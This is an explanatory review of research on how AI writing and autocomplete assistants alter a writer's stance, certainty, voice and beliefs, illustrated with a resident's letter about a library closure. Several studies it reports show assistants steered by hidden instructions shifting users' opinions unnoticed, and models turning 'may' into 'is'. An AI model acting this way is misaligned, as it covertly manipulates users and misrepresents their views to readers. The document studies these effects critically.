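Opinions settle when another step no longer changes them, so *x* = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × (0.9*x* + 0.08), which gives *x* = 0.176 / 0.37, or about 0.476. Without the editor, everyone would have stayed at 0.4. The total change of 0.076 is almost twice the 0.04 that a single edit adds to a post. In the last row, everyone still leans slightly against the proposal, but all their posts lean slightly in favour, so a newcomer reading them would get the majority view wrong.

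Repeated influence doesn't always make the bias larger. For people who are equally stubborn and influence each other evenly, the final shift is the single-edit bias multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

In the example, the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9. If stubbornness were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the multiplier would be about 0.6, and people's opinions would shift by less than a single edit changes a post. With *m* at 0.9, the bias grows only if stubbornness is below about 0.47.

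Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users. They replaced the straight-line formula with curves estimated from Gemma's edits, and in the main comparison 60% of the users had their posts edited. The average opinion on abortion moved in the direction of Gemma's bias, by up to 8.9 times the average bias of a single edit. The shift was largest when users weren't very stubborn, opinion was almost evenly divided, and Gemma's bias favoured the smaller side.

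The 8.9 figure is the highest of many results, and a high multiple of a very small bias can still be small. The simulations also assume that people respond to posts as the equations describe, that the same users run every post through the same model, and that they never object to the result. Experiments with people support the original model of opinion, but nobody has yet observed an AI editor shifting a real network in this way. Still, the situation is plausible. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered users a button for improving their posts, which it has since withdrawn.

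The company that runs a tool can also influence its bias through instructions that most users never see. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a feature on X in which the model Grok adds context to explain a post. Grok's statements supported anti-abortion posts more often than pro-choice posts. The researchers traced most of the difference to one line in X's instructions that told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without that line, they found no statistically significant bias. The study tested explanations rather than edits, but editing tools usually have hidden instructions too.

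### Writing from a stance

Liu and colleagues had models write new arguments rather than revise existing ones. Each model received a proposition and one of five stances on a scale, and wrote an argument of up to 100 words. The same model then read the argument in a fresh session and chose the stance it expressed. Averaged over 112 debate propositions, none of the nine models chose the original stance more than 70% of the time.

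Moderate stances were the least likely to survive revision. With GPT-5.4, "agree strongly" came back unchanged 99.6% of the time, but "agree" only 14.7% and "disagree" 13.6%. Most of the moderate stances that changed became the strong version of the same opinion. The essays about money were neutral instead, perhaps because the task was very different. A model that has to argue for one side in 100 words will tend to list reasons and leave out doubts, whereas a model answering an open question can describe both sides, and a mild opinion is easily lost in either case.

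Part of the problem is that GPT-5.4 can misread how strongly a text disagrees. Nine people read 100 of its arguments about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". When the model had been told to disagree, the readers' majority label was never "disagree strongly", but GPT-5.4 consistently gave the same arguments that label. The model also wrote arguments for the wrong side. When it had been told to argue for the moderate "agree", all 20 of its arguments disagreed with the proposition, according to the readers' majority label. This was only one proposition, and an unusual one to put to an AI, so the result may not hold for other subjects.

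Even if the letter is accurate, how the council reads it could matter to the resident. A busy council might use an AI to sort or summarise the letters it receives, and the AI could group a resident who admits that 212 isn't many with someone who thinks no library should ever close.

### How certain a claim sounds

A model can also strengthen a text's position by removing a single "may". In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rephrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged which sentence in each pair sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. One radiology report gave lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, and the small model Qwen3 8B stated it as the cause.

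When the models paraphrased scientific findings, they changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the sentences. Across the rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Certainty changed more often when the models rewrote findings in the style of *The New York Times*, and two models changed it in about three-quarters of the sentences. They replaced cautious wording with phrases such as "scientists have discovered".

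These judgements are fairly subjective. When Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare some of the same pairs, the participants agreed only weakly. The judging model matched the average human judgement better than the typical participant did, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the judgement on any one sentence.

In the library note, the resident writes that "they want to shut it in April", which describes a plan. While tidying the prose, an assistant could easily change this to say that the library "will close in April". In a letter to the people making the decision, that wording concedes that they have already made it.

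### Damage over repeated edits

People often ask an assistant for several revisions, such as a shorter version and then a more formal one, and each revision can add its own changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In the scientific sentences, Belem and colleagues found that most of the change came with the first paraphrase, so damage doesn't always build up.

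Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested much longer chains of edits. They collected documents from 52 fields, including accounting, fiction, recipes and music notation, and wrote pairs of instructions that should cancel out. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, and a fresh session merges them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect editor would return the original, so the researchers can measure the damage by comparing the result with the original, without a separate correct answer for each edit.

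After ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models had lost about 25% of the documents' content on average. They had lost only 3% to 6% after the first round trip, so a quick trial would have made them look quite safe. In most rounds, the models returned the document almost intact, but occasionally one did serious damage. Rounds that lost at least ten percentage points accounted for about 80% of the total loss. The best models also tended to corrupt content more than delete it. An editor who reads the final version can miss corrupted content more easily than a gap, because a recipe that lists 800 grams of butter instead of 200 still looks complete.

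The researchers compared different kinds of editing for one of the models, GPT-5.2. Tasks that reorganised the whole document, such as splitting and merging, caused more damage than local changes, which suggests that asking a model to restructure an argument is riskier than asking it for local edits. Basic file-editing tools didn't reduce the damage, and the four models tested with them did slightly worse on average.

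Microsoft, where the authors work, later published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes the experiment as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34%. It adds that commercial products can reduce such errors with extra checks, and that the benchmark doesn't measure how well people's work turns out.

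The library letter would probably lose less than these figures suggest. Most of the documents ran to several thousand words or symbols. With documents about a quarter of the standard length, GPT-5.4 lost about 9% after 20 edits instead of 29%. Each edit in the experiment also started from the previous result, with no access to the original. In a chat, the resident's note stays in the conversation, so the resident can ask the assistant to go back to it for each new version. That wouldn't prevent errors, but it should keep an error in one version from carrying over to the next.

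### Why polishing can still leave claims alone

These results seem hard to reconcile with those of Liao and colleagues, who found that the newer models they tested left most of the computer scientists' claims unchanged when asked only to polish the text.

Much of the difference in results comes from what the researchers asked the AI to do. Abdulhai and colleagues mostly asked for a rewrite and attached an expert's criticism. When they asked only for grammar fixes and attached no comments, the essays barely changed either. Liao and colleagues also saw far more changes when criticism was involved.

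The two teams also looked for different changes. The polishing experiment's rates of softening and retraction would not include a claim that went from "may" to "is", or a post that moved from 0.60 to 0.68 on a scale of support. The polishing results are therefore good evidence that models don't retreat from a writer's claims when nobody asks them to check those claims, but weaker evidence about whether models overstate claims or change the tone.

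A published paper is already formal, so a model can polish it without changing very much. Chen and Chen compared 14 combinations of editor and request. With each additional 10% of words changed, the edits lost about 10 percentage points more of the information about hostility, but less than one point more of the information about topic or whether a message was positive. Qwen3 14B changed only 10% of the words when asked to polish, and it preserved nearly everything they measured.

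Which words a revision changes also matters. Translating messages into German and back changed 21% of the words but removed little of the hostility. Llama, by contrast, deleted the swearing from 82% of the messages that contained any. It seems to have removed words as if correcting bad writing, and those words often showed how the writer felt.

The library note is much closer to those messages than to a computer science paper, so an assistant has to change more words to polish it. Those words could easily include the admission about the visitor figure and the hint about the flats. The polished letter would almost certainly still oppose the closure, but it might contain a weaker concession and no accusation.

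## How AI revision changes a writer's voice and makes texts alike

A polished letter can keep the resident's position and still sound like somebody else. Researchers can count some of the habits that make up a writer's voice. Most are mundane, such as how often the writer uses "and", or whether they write "can't" or "cannot".

### How researchers measure voice

Function words, the small grammatical words such as "the", "of", "she" and "would", are some of the most useful for recognising a writer. They appear in every text, whatever the subject, and few writers choose them deliberately. Burrows's Delta, a standard test of authorship, compares how often two texts use the most common words, most of which are function words. Suppose "and" makes up 3% of a typical text, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. A text with 4% scores +2 for that word and a text with 2.5% scores −1,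 so the two differ by 3. Delta is the average of these differences over perhaps a hundred words, and a low average suggests that the same person wrote both.

Researchers also count contractions, first-person pronouns and punctuation marks, and measure word length, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. Here are four of these measures for the library note and the value-for-money letter.

| Measure | Resident's note | Value-for-money letter |
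| --- | --- | --- |
| Contractions per 100 words (with or without the apostrophe) | 9 | 0 |
| First-person pronouns per 100 words | 4 | 0 |
| Characters per word | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Words per sentence | 18 | 24 |

These numbers don't measure many of the changes a reader would notice. If an assistant replaced "Jean on the desk" with "Anne on the till", the numbers would all stay the same, but the resident would object immediately.

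Some studies instead use a style embedding. Like the embeddings in the studies of stance, it turns a text into a list of numbers, but its developers train it on texts by known authors to give similar numbers to texts by the same person, even when the texts cover different subjects. It can pick up habits that nobody thought to count, but researchers can't easily tell which ones.

### Three hundred personal stories

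*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) examines how much of a writer's voice survives AI revision. It uses 300 first-person accounts of personal experiences, averaging 244 words, from Reddit, oral-history interviews and several other sources. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every account under three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. One prompt asked the model to improve the account while preserving its meaning, another asked only for a rewrite, and the third asked for an improvement that preserved "the author's voice and emotional tone".

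Van Nuenen compared the rewrites with the originals on 13 markers of style. When asked to improve the stories, all three models moved all 13 markers in the same direction. This table gives the average change for six of them and what happened when the prompt mentioned the author's voice.

| Marker | "Improve" | "Improve", preserving voice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contractions | −31% | Almost no change on average |
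| First-person pronouns | −9% | Nearly as large a fall |
| Share of the text made up of its commonest words | −11.5% | −8% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +53% | +35% |
| Word length | +8.5% | Less than half the effect |
| Emotion words | +14% | Less than half the effect |

The models were also very fond of dashes. Only 26% of the original stories contained one, against 72% of the improved versions.

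To combine markers with different units, van Nuenen divided each change by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 counts as a large effect. The average change was 1.11 when the models were asked to "improve" a story and 1.16 when they were asked to "rewrite" it, so they weren't just responding to a hint that the story needed improving. Asking them to preserve the author's voice lowered the average to 0.76, about two-thirds of the usual change.

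The request worked better on things the models add, such as emotion words, than on things they remove, such as "I" and "the". The main exception was contractions, which GPT-5.4 and Claude used slightly more than the writers had. This suggests that the models treated contractions as a sign of voice and added too many.

Claude sometimes overdid the rest of the voice too. One writer had messaged a worried-looking stranger online because they liked to keep everyone happy, "including strangers". Claude, told to preserve the voice, wrote "Even strangers. Maybe especially strangers." and added that something inside the narrator had shifted. These changes don't sound like the writer. Across all 300 stories, Claude's rewrites were more alike when it was told to preserve the voice than when it was simply asked to improve the text. The variation between stories fell on 95% of the 58 features that van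 Nuenen checked, compared with 78% for the plain request. The other two models showed little or no such effect.

Van Nuenen also tested whether a program could match each improved story to its original by style alone. Guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time. The program found the right original for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. A person could easily have matched most of them by plot, so the low rates mean only that little of the original style remained. The rates are also rough, because these texts are much shorter than those normally used in authorship tests.

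GPT-5.4 made the lightest edits in these tests, but it also made the texts more predictable than the other models did. Van Nuenen used GPT-2, an old and much smaller model, to estimate how predictable each text was. By this measure, GPT-5.4's rewrites were 23% less surprising than the originals, compared with 9% for Claude's and 5% for Gemini's.

One change affects reasoning as well as style. The rewrites contained fewer causal words, such as "because" and "therefore", and more phrases expressing hindsight. Asking for the author's voice restored very few of the causal words. This change mostly affects the mood of a personal story, but it could do more damage to an argument.

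### Putting the voice back

A writer could let the AI produce a draft and then edit it until it sounds like them. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people try this on texts where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apologies. For some tasks, participants listed a few details, OpenAI's o4-mini drafted about 150 words, and they edited the draft. For the other tasks, they wrote alone.

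Each participant's edits moved the draft closer in style to that person's own writing, and more so than to other people's, as measured by a style embedding. One participant cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Another changed "cozy" to "comfortable". But the edited texts were still much closer in style to AI writing than to the participants' unassisted writing, and they were more similar to each other than texts that people had written alone were.

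The participants, however, rated the edited drafts as just as true to their style as the texts they had written themselves. They may have missed the traces of the AI, or noticed them and not cared. The embedding may also respond to things that people don't consider part of their style, since its scores correlated only weakly with the participants' ratings (0.24). Baumler and colleagues also had only two unassisted texts from each person for comparison, written for different tasks from the edited ones, so they may have underestimated how well people recovered their style.

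The AI could also spoil the voice more easily in this case than in the resident's, because here it wrote the first draft. The resident's library note already has a voice, so an assistant that starts from it doesn't have to invent one.

### From one writer to many

If a model pushes everyone's writing in the same direction, texts by different people should become more alike, which researchers call homogenization. Two papers from 2024 did much to establish this idea. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote argumentative essays with a model trained to follow instructions produced less varied essays as a group. Doshi and Hauser gave writers story ideas from a model, which made the individual stories better but more similar to one another. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites both papers along with a brainstorming study by Anderson and colleagues, in which people using a model felt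 more productive while their ideas became more alike.

Each writer in these studies could benefit and have no reason to complain, because the loss shows only when somebody compares the texts. Researchers have since looked for this loss in much larger collections, in writing from different cultures, and under other ways of dividing the work between people and AI. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), for example, studies what a person contributes at different stages of a process that AI mostly runs.

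The largest of the newer studies is *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* by Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. It reports that rewriting by language models reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. For this test, the team had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish or rephrase 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research papers from before ChatGPT's release. The whole study covers more than 880,000 texts, but most of these are stories, local news articles and research abstracts that the team used to track changes in writing since 2018.

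Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a percentage fall in variance is larger than the matching fall in distance. A fall of 21% to 50% in variance means that the typical distance from the average text fell by about 11% to 29%. But when Gemini rephrased the Reddit stories, the fall was too small to distinguish from chance, and when Llama corrected the grammar of the research texts, their variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111. The three models are several generations old, though van Nuenen found a similar narrowing with much newer ones.

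The models mostly kept the meaning, at least by the study's measure. In 87% of cases, the similarity between the embeddings of the original and the rewrite was above 0.95 out of 1, though a high score doesn't guarantee that every claim survived. The wording could change a lot even when the meaning stayed roughly the same. In one original, a prisoner strapped to a chair can still twist from side to side. GPT-3.5, when asked for an academic version, wrote that "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained".

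The evidence from published writing is less direct. After ChatGPT's release, the variance in complexity declined in the Reddit stories, the research abstracts and the local news. The share of AI-written text in earlier months helped to predict later variance in the stories and abstracts, but not in the news. The abstracts had been growing more alike before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't be the only cause there, although their variance fell faster afterwards.

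Sourati and colleagues then asked whether a text still reveals anything about its author. They trained classifiers to guess traits such as age group, personality and political party from people's writing, and ran them again on AI rewrites of the same texts. The average accuracy score fell by six points out of 100. For age group it fell from 35 to 26, where random guessing would score 24. The rewrites also made authors look older, more often male and more often Democrats, including when the author was a Republican. A classifier like these, or a councillor, might use phrases such as the resident's "My mum" and "I'm not stupid" to guess who is writing.

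### Indian and American writers

A shared default is likely to be closer to some people's writing than to others'. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 people from India and 58 from the United States. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each on a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks off. Of the 118 participants, 65 randomly chosen ones wrote with GPT-4o, which suggested up to ten words whenever they paused, and the other 53 wrote without AI.

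The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts also became more alike within each country, but by less. To see how much each group had changed, Agarwal and colleagues compared Indians who had used AI with Americans who hadn't, and then the reverse. Both comparisons showed some convergence, but the Indian writers had moved about twice as far towards the Americans' natural style as the Americans had towards theirs. The exact statistics deserve some caution because the analysis treats thousands of pairs of texts as independent observations, although all the texts came from 118 people.

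A program trained to tell which country a writer came from was right 90.6% of the time when people wrote without AI and 83.5% when they wrote with it. Some of that accuracy could be due to subject matter, since a text about Diwali is easy to place. The email to the boss had no festivals or food in it, and there the program's accuracy fell from 82.9% without AI to 60% with it. That is only slightly better than always guessing "India", which would have been right for 55% of the people who used AI.

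Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence. The suggestions reduced errors by about the same amount in both groups, and for the Indian writers the reduction wasn't statistically significant.

An Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who used the suggestions, still mentioned lamps and fireworks, but much of the rest was about family gatherings, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which could equally describe Christmas. The model's first festival suggestion was always Christmas, and its first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi.

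With the suggestions, the Indian writers finished about 35% faster and the Americans about 30% faster, but the Indian writers accepted more suggestions to get that gain and changed them more often. The study tested autocomplete rather than revision, and it used GPT-4o, which is an old model by now. An assistant that rewrites a finished draft can work from the writer's own details, such as the lamps and the goddess, but it can also replace them all at once.

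### Why models change so much, and in the same direction

One explanation is that the model usually rewrites the whole passage, so every word is open to change. But models can copy text faithfully, as some did when fixing bugs. Rewriting the whole passage also doesn't explain why different models change a text in the same way. Van Nuenen's three models all cut the pronouns, and so did the three that Abdulhai and colleagues tested on the student essays. Those three also used more nouns and adjectives.

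Training on human ratings is a better candidate explanation. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then have people rate its answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and adjust the base model to score well without straying too far from where it started. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour typical text, perhaps because people like what is familiar and easy to read. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair addressed the same question and were rated equally correct. The answer that was more predictable to a base model tended to be rated more helpful.

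*Verbalized Sampling* also works out what this preference does to a model. Suppose the reward for a text is its real quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, so that α measures how much raters favour typical text. Let β be the strength of the penalty for straying from the base model. Among texts of equal quality, the trained model's probabilities are then proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to the power

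γ = 1 + α / β

If raters have any preference for typical text, γ is greater than 1, and common wordings replace some of the rare ones. For example, suppose the base model uses a standard phrase nine times in ten and an equally good but odder one the rest of the time. If γ is 3, their shares become proportional to 0.9³ and 0.1³, or 0.729 and 0.001, so the odder phrase appears in only about one text in 730. "Funny how" could disappear from a model's writing this way even if no rater disliked it.

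This explanation may blame the raters too much. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models with people on several superficial features of answers. The features had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' preferences but −0.12 with people's, so reward models can exaggerate or even reverse what raters want. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the problem to the penalty for straying, which it says makes models overweight majority opinions. These explanations are compatible, and other research at least supports the view that the problem arises during preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that found output was varied after the earlier stage of training on example answers but lost variety once training on preferences began.

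The theory is also about writing from scratch rather than revision. When the prompt contains a draft, the most predictable continuation might well be a copy of it, so a preference for predictable text could preserve the writer's words. The model must also learn that a request to "improve" a text calls for different words. Raters who see a nearly unchanged text may think the model has been lazy, but none of these studies tests that. Van Nuenen's experiment can't separate the effects of different training stages either.

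Van Nuenen found that the vocabulary of each story became more varied while the stories became more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training models to follow instructions likewise makes vocabulary more varied but sentence structure and meaning less so. The resident says "212" three times without looking for a synonym, but if every model avoids repeating words, every text will have a varied vocabulary, and the texts will be alike in that way too.

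The remaining explanation is that different companies' models learn from much the same data. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same open-ended requests and found an average similarity of 71% to 82% between answers from different models. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest that the companies may share sources of data or that their models may have learned from other models' text. They don't test either idea, and they say the exact causes are unclear.

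Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, doubt that the similarity is so striking. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which raises their similarity score. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% passed the 0.8 mark that Jiang and colleagues used as a sign of convergence. Ordinary pairs passed it two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all the convergence. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Neither team asked people for metaphors, but many people would probably choose a river too.

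### Training models to leave more alone

If training causes much of the sameness, different training should reduce it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* splits the penalty for straying from the original model into two parts, so that developers can adjust the output's variety, and reports more variety in both wording and meaning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained small models on an artificial language whose true variety was known, and found that further training on examples can bring a model's variety closer to that of the language. Users can also get more variety by changing the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, the creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with a direct request.

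None of this would necessarily help the resident, because a model with more varied output might make each user's text sound different without making it sound like that user. The goal of revision is to stay close to a particular draft.

The simplest way to train for that would be to penalize the model for every change the user didn't ask for. Deciding which changes those are is difficult. It should be easiest for grammar corrections, where people largely agree on what is wrong, and hardest for a request like the resident's. A model could also avoid the penalty by returning the draft untouched, so the reward for quality would have to be strong enough that it still makes the requested edits.

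Developers could also reward a revision for matching the writer's earlier texts on a style embedding. But in Baumler and colleagues' study, some of the edits that brought a text closer to a participant's own style were apparent typos and unusual punctuation. A model that learned to maximise the score might leave the apostrophes out of "didnt" and "thats", which the resident would almost certainly prefer to have fixed. The weak link between the scores and people's judgements is another reason not to rely on the embedding alone. A developer could instead train on writers' decisions to accept or reject individual changes, though a model wouldn't learn much from people who approve nearly everything.

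### When sounding alike is useful

Editors made texts more alike long before AI did. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's editors applied a house style to every engineer's report, and nobody seems to have minded losing the engineers' own punctuation. When texts share conventions, readers know where to look. A councillor with forty letters to read would be grateful if each one named the branch in its first sentence and said plainly what the writer wanted.

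Some writers also want to lose a style that marks them out. They may be writing in a second language, or have learned that readers take them less seriously because of their age, region or schooling. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that removing clues to a writer's background could protect people from surveillance and discrimination. It would be patronising for an assistant to insist on preserving a voice the writer wants to lose.

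This is a good reply to anyone who treats every loss of variety as a harm, but a weaker defence of what models do by default. The rewrites in Sourati and colleagues' study made authors look older, more male and more liberal, so they didn't obscure authors' identities in a neutral way. The Indian writers hadn't asked to sound American. And the models in van Nuenen's study kept changing the style of people's stories even when the prompt told them to preserve it, so it is currently harder for a writer to keep a distinctive style than to lose it.

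The counts don't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. The resident might be glad to lose "ok so" but sorry to lose "I'm not stupid", and both cuts would count as a move towards formal prose. The counts also don't show that readers notice the changes. Van Nuenen leaves open which of the 13 changes a human reader would perceive, and Baumler and colleagues didn't show the edited wedding vows to anybody who knew the writer.

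It is also unclear how a human editor would compare. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models with students revising their own essays, but people naturally keep more of their own words. Neither van Nuenen nor Sourati and colleagues had professional editors work on the same texts, and a heavy-handed editor might also expand the contractions and vary the vocabulary. Forty different editors would at least return the letters in different styles, though, whereas councillors might mistake forty letters revised by the same assistant for copies of a template.

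## How AI suggestions change what the writer believes

The resident might send the value-for-money letter but still believe that the council owes the branch to the few people who use it. The letter would then misrepresent the resident's view, though the resident could still correct it at a council meeting. Or the resident might read the letter a few times, send it, and start to think that the closure really is a question of cost. The letter is the same in both cases, so researchers can't tell them apart by comparing it with the note and have to ask the resident.

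Studies of revision seldom measure whether the writer's beliefs change. Abdulhai and colleagues found more neutral essays among heavy users of AI, but their questionnaires covered attitudes to language models and creativity, not views on the essay topic, money and happiness. The best evidence about beliefs comes from studies of autocomplete, which suggests the next words as a person types.

### Social media, for and against

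Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues ran the first large experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They had 1,506 people in the United States reply to a mock Reddit post asking whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others wrote with an assistant, built on the early OpenAI model GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. Hidden instructions made the model argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad. Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended side.

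People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explains some of this, since the people who finished fastest shifted most towards their assistant's view. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and the effect, though smaller, persisted among those who spent four to six minutes on the task.

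Participants then answered a survey about their own views. In the unaided group, 35% said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The assistants moved the survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations and the opinions in the posts by about 0.5. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests some people posted opinions they didn't fully hold.

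Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for people's views before the task, because stating a view might have committed them to it. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but nobody can tell which individuals changed their minds. At the end, the researchers asked participants what they had thought beforehand, and the assistants had shifted those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. This effect is small, but it makes checking a revision with the writer less reliable. If an assistant shows the resident a finished letter and then asks what they originally meant, the letter may already have influenced the answer.

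### Testing, fracking and the death penalty

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) is a follow-up that addresses the missing baseline. It reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that GPT-3.5 offered some of them phrases of about 24 words in favour of the tests. Afterwards, the opinions of those who saw the suggestions were nearly half a point more favourable to the tests than the control group's on a five-point scale, or roughly an eighth of the scale's range.

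Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions. The list had less effect than the autocomplete. If the suggestions worked only by telling people things they hadn't considered, the list should have worked about as well, so Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people putting the AI's views into their own writing. But autocomplete also offers one argument at a time, fitted to the sentence in progress, whereas people can skim a list. The result therefore shows that the effect depends on how people receive the arguments, but not necessarily on whether they write them down.

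In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. According to Dolan, the opinions of people who received suggestions shifted towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the control group's opinions didn't shift. This is the strongest evidence that suggestions can change opinions people already hold, because it compares each person's later opinions with their earlier ones.

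Few participants noticed the bias. Roughly three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In one case, a participant typed "In my view" and the AI continued that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. That argument is respectable on its own, and the imbalance shows only across a series of suggestions, which a writer sees one by one. People may notice bias more easily when they disagree with the suggestions. In the 2023 experiment, 30% of those whose views the model contradicted said its suggestions weren't balanced, compared with 10% of those whose views it supported.

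Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected warnings to help, but people who were told that the AI was biased, either before the task or immediately afterwards, did not shift their views any less. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped". In a follow-up with 669 writers, Röttger and colleagues warned some that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, but those writers corrected the AI's paragraphs no more often than the others did.

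Warnings do seem to work in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that people who classified tissue samples with an AI's advice were less likely to pick up its bias if they had been warned. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a short conversation with ChatGPT about an economic misconception persuaded people less when they thought ChatGPT was politically biased. In both studies, the AI makes a claim and the person judges it. Autocomplete instead finishes the writer's own sentence, which may give the writer less reason to be suspicious.

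### What writers do when a suggestion appears

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens between the suggestion and the finished text. They had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then replayed each session and asked the writer what they had been thinking at each pause.

Participants generally started with their own material. One remembered his wife losing friends over political arguments online. When a suggestion appeared, usually within a second or two of a pause, they stopped composing and read it. "I'm not in my head thinking," one said. "I'm reading." They then only had to decide whether they agreed with the suggestion, which takes much less effort than deciding what they thought about social media.

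Some people accepted any suggestion that didn't contradict what they had planned to say. One had meant to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Two said that after a few good suggestions, they began pressing the tab key to accept more without reading them to the end.

Participants then adapted the text they had accepted. They shortened it, changed "however" to "but", or added an example from their own lives, but mostly kept the idea. Suggestions could still influence people who rejected them. Two participants who disagreed with the AI wrote rebuttals, and so wrote about the subject it had raised. Participants generally felt in full control because they could delete anything, but they had no say in which suggestions appeared. Bhat and colleagues compare this to research on the news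 media, which found that coverage affects which issues the public considers important.

To see whether this happens more widely, the researchers analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and sorted the text into 20 topics. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that a person wrote about it by 3.97. A topic that would otherwise appear in one essay in five would then appear in about half. When they counted only words that people had typed themselves, the odds still rose by a factor of 1.65.

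These figures probably overstate the AI's influence, because the model continued whatever a person had just typed, so somebody already writing about loneliness would tend to get suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem and also suggests that the AI influenced what people wrote. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the unaided group did, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

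Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman worked on all three studies, and the third reuses data from the first, so a replication by an independent group would be valuable.

### Why writing something might change a belief

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the cause of the shift. There are several candidates.

People may come to believe what they have written. According to self-perception theory, people work out some of their opinions by observing their own behaviour, so someone who has just written that standardised tests are fair may conclude that they think so. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts the same result because writing something they don't believe makes people uncomfortable, and changing the belief removes the discomfort.

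Suggestions may also direct the writer's attention. A person who has spent five minutes writing about the harms of social media will have those harms in mind when they take the survey and probably give a more critical answer, even if they haven't learned anything new. Psychologists call this biased scanning.

Or people may do less thinking of their own. In the logs, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from the AI on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Bhat and colleagues estimate that these people spent at least 37 to 42 seconds, out of about four minutes, evaluating suggestions. They might otherwise have spent some of that time remembering their own experiences and finding reasons that could have affected their opinions.

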